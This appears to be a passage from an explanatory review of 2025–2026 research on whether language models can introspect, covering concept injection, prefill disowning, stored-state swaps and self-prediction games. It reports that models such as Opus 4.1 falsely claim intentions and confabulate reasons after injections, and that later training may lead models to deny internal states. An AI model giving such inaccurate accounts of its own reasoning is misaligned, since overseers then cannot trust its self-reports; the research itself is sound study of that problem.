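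Lindsey tested whether earlier states matter by changing them while keeping the text the same. The method, concept injection, steers the model with a vector that represents a concept. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey took the state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. All of these states come before the answer, so the vector reflects what is distinctive about a model that is about to discuss bread. Lindsey then added the vector to the states at the sentence's tokens, at one layer per trial, and tested 50 random sentence-word pairs over a range of layers and strengths.

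| Injected concept | Position | Does the model disown the word? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Usually |
| The prefilled word | The sentence, before the word | Less often, at some layers |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the word | More often than with the matching concept |
| The prefilled word | The question after the word | About as often as without an injection |

The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. In the random-word condition, disturbing the model's states in another way did not have the same effect, so the concept has to match the prefilled word. The last row shows that activating the concept of bread while the model answers the question about its intention is not enough. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

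Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in disowned words, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared each model's largest drop across all the layers and strengths, so we can be more confident that the effect exists in Opus 4.1 than about how large it is in any one model.

### A false account of an intention

The experiment shows that a model's later report about a word can depend on its states before that word, but not that the model stores a finished intention and looks it up. Injecting "bread" into the sentence's tokens may change how the model represents the sentence, so that bread seems a natural association when the model processes the sentence again. Lindsey allows for this, noting that the model could draw on anything from the raw text to a late-layer prediction of its reply.

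The injection also makes the model's answer less accurate. Opus 4.1 didn't choose the prefilled word in any of the conditions, so it is wrong when it claims that it intended the word. It also invents a reason why the word came to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, it gave its reason confidently, while in the "bread" example it gave a strange one and then backed away from it. These reasons are confabulations, since they describe thinking that never took place.

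A model's ordinary explanations could be wrong in the same way. Checking whether a word was expected gives the model one piece of information, and it may make up the rest of the explanation.

Models can also detect a prefill from its style, without checking it against an earlier intention. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of prefills that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms. It also found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text as foreign.

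### Changing the stored question after the answer

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weights model. They paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

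When the researchers inserted "Haggis is" after the open prompt, the model usually detected the insertion. They then replaced the stored keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the haggis prompt. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, its probability for the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

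In the reverse swap, the model answered the open prompt freely, and the researchers then replaced the stored states with those from the specific prompt. In all eight areas they tried, the model falsely reported that its answer had been prefilled, though the best moment for the swap varied.

The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, as long as it came before the verdict. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to report on it. Gemma, by contrast, stores its confidence just after an answer. The late swap is consistent with Lindsey's finding that injection after the prefilled word had no effect, because G. and Lindsey changed the stored states at the user's earlier tokens.

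The swap also replaced the model's record of the question. Once the stored question is about haggis, an answer about haggis is on topic and an answer about pizza looks wrong. The model may have compared its answer with the question rather than with a planned topic. A stricter test would change the planned topic but not the stored question.

G. and Lindsey did rule out the possibility that Llama detects a prefill as a run of surprising tokens, which it could do because it represents how surprising each incoming token is. They split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty and a part at right angles to them. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect.

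### Detecting an injection from an earlier turn

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injection continued while the model replied, so the model could have been responding to the ongoing disturbance.

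Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed that possibility. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first user message and a fixed first reply. They then switched the injection off, asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. The transcript was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in that probability had to come from the states stored during the first turn.

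When the prompt only described the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt also explained how a model can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. These figures are averages over nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming.

The researchers also converted the states at intermediate layers into next-word probabilities. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers, so a study of the model's replies alone would have missed much of the signal.

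The injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers, so it didn't simply make the model agree with everything. But it changed that probability by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, the change was larger on these questions than on the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be a general change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

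Naming the concept is a harder test, because a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and measured the mutual information between the injected concept x and the predicted one y:

I = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The result is 0 bits if the prediction is unrelated to the injection and log₂ 9 (3.17) bits if the prediction is always right. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. Under that prompt, the predictions read from a late layer were almost always right for "programming" and never right for "cats" or "bread".

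The prompt had an unpredictable effect on detection. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed salient worked better than describing the injection correctly, and it worked best when the researchers added meaningless filler text. The document about introspection lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy with and without an injection) from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that a model could answer the vague question from the injected concept itself, since the injection makes that concept more salient. The model would not need to represent anything about its own state to do this.

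### How models notice an injection

A model can detect something unusual without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's injected-thought test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, about three-quarters were "apple". The guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, which suggests that the model detected a disturbance but made up its content.

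Some of these detections may also have come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At one layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so this tendency can't account for all the reports.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features, called evidence carriers and gates. Evidence carriers are in the layers soon after the injection and become more active as the disturbance grows, with different concepts activating different carriers. Gates are in later layers and promote the default answer "no". Evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

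The circuit is absent from the model before its later training. That version reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training it only to imitate the preferred replies did not produce the ability.

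Later training also seems to hide some of it. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. The models may have learned to deny having thoughts, which would also explain why Qwen's signal faded in its last layers.

Since nobody injects concepts into models during training, this circuit probably serves some other purpose. Lindsey suggests that a general check on how likely each word was could help a model predict text and notice prefills. But the prefill effect in Opus 4.1 peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, and injecting concepts at the layer best for detecting them didn't change how the model responded to prefills. So we can't assume that the Gemma circuit explains how Opus disowns a word.

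### Privileged access

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Under a loose definition, a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that a person who learns of their fever from a thermometer would meet this definition, although anyone else could read the same thermometer. It proposes that introspection must give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

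The argument uses an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Each sentence had to be about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Some also had to be factual, and others "crazy". The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

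In a second test, other models guessed the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. The model that wrote the sentence guessed no more accurately than they did, and none of them did better than chance.

Temperature is an unusual thing to ask a model about because it takes effect only after the last layer has produced its scores, so no hidden state holds the setting. A model would have to infer it from how often the chosen words were ones it had given low probability, information an outsider doesn't automatically have. The failure shows that these models didn't use that information, but we can learn little from it about states that the network does compute.

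By the stricter definition, Lindsey's prefill experiment gives mixed evidence. The model's verdict on whether it intended the prefilled word changes although the text stays the same, so the verdict must depend on something an outside reader cannot see. But a reader could correctly say that "bread" was unintended in every condition, while the injected model gets it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses private information, but not that this information makes its reports more reliable than an outsider's. The test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues comes closer to meeting the definition, because someone who reads only the transcript cannot tell which runs contained an injection.

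Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection either. They also require a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a state's length passed some threshold. It would detect many injections without representing anything about its own thoughts.

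One experiment tested whether models detect injected concepts specifically or anything unusual. It included normal trials, trials with an injected concept, and trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported injections in the prompt-only trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. This suggests that the models detect unusual states in general.

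But such a detector doesn't react to every oddity in the text. When Lederman and Mahowald prefilled an out-of-place word such as "Bread." but injected nothing, neither model reported an injected thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replaced one of several candidate words with an odd one and asked models to locate an injection. The models picked the odd word at most 11 percent of the time. Prompts that push a model toward a concept may disturb its states more than a single strange word.

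### Anticipating an answer that is out of sight

In the prefill experiment, the model can see the word it has to judge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Second Chance Game, which hides the model's earlier answer. The model first answers a set of questions. Later, in a new prompt, it sees one of them again and is told that its answer was incorrect and that it should choose a different one. To do so reliably, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that.

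The stored states from the first attempt are gone, so the model can't look up its earlier intention. The game tests the other strategy Lindsey describes, recomputing the likely answer from the question.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which said that the response had been lost in transmission and asked the model to choose again. The score is

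lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 52 percent in the game, its lift is 0.32/0.80 = 0.40. A model that always avoided its first answer would have a lift of 1. Many of the models had a positive lift, and newer and larger ones tended to have higher lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

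A model could also change its answer without anticipating it. Blind guessing among four options would change 75 percent of answers, more than any of the models managed. Ackerman checked three such strategies on multiple-choice questions:

- **Guessing at random** would give chance accuracy on questions the model had first answered wrongly. Nearly all the models did better than that.
- **Choosing an implausible option** would not favor the model's second choice from the first round. Most models did favor it.
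- **Adding noise** would make the model's probabilities more spread out than in the first round. This happened in several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, so their results are ambiguous.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all three checks on both sets of questions. These models apparently lowered the probability of the answer they would otherwise have given and gave the next best one instead.

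The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of in the first round. If they had worked out their first answer and avoided it, the answers they were surest of should have been the easiest to avoid. A strong preference for an answer may instead persist even when the model is told to choose another.

The game doesn't establish privileged access, because it compares each model only with its own neutral version. Having a second model try to avoid the first model's answers would show whether a model can anticipate its own answers better than another model can.
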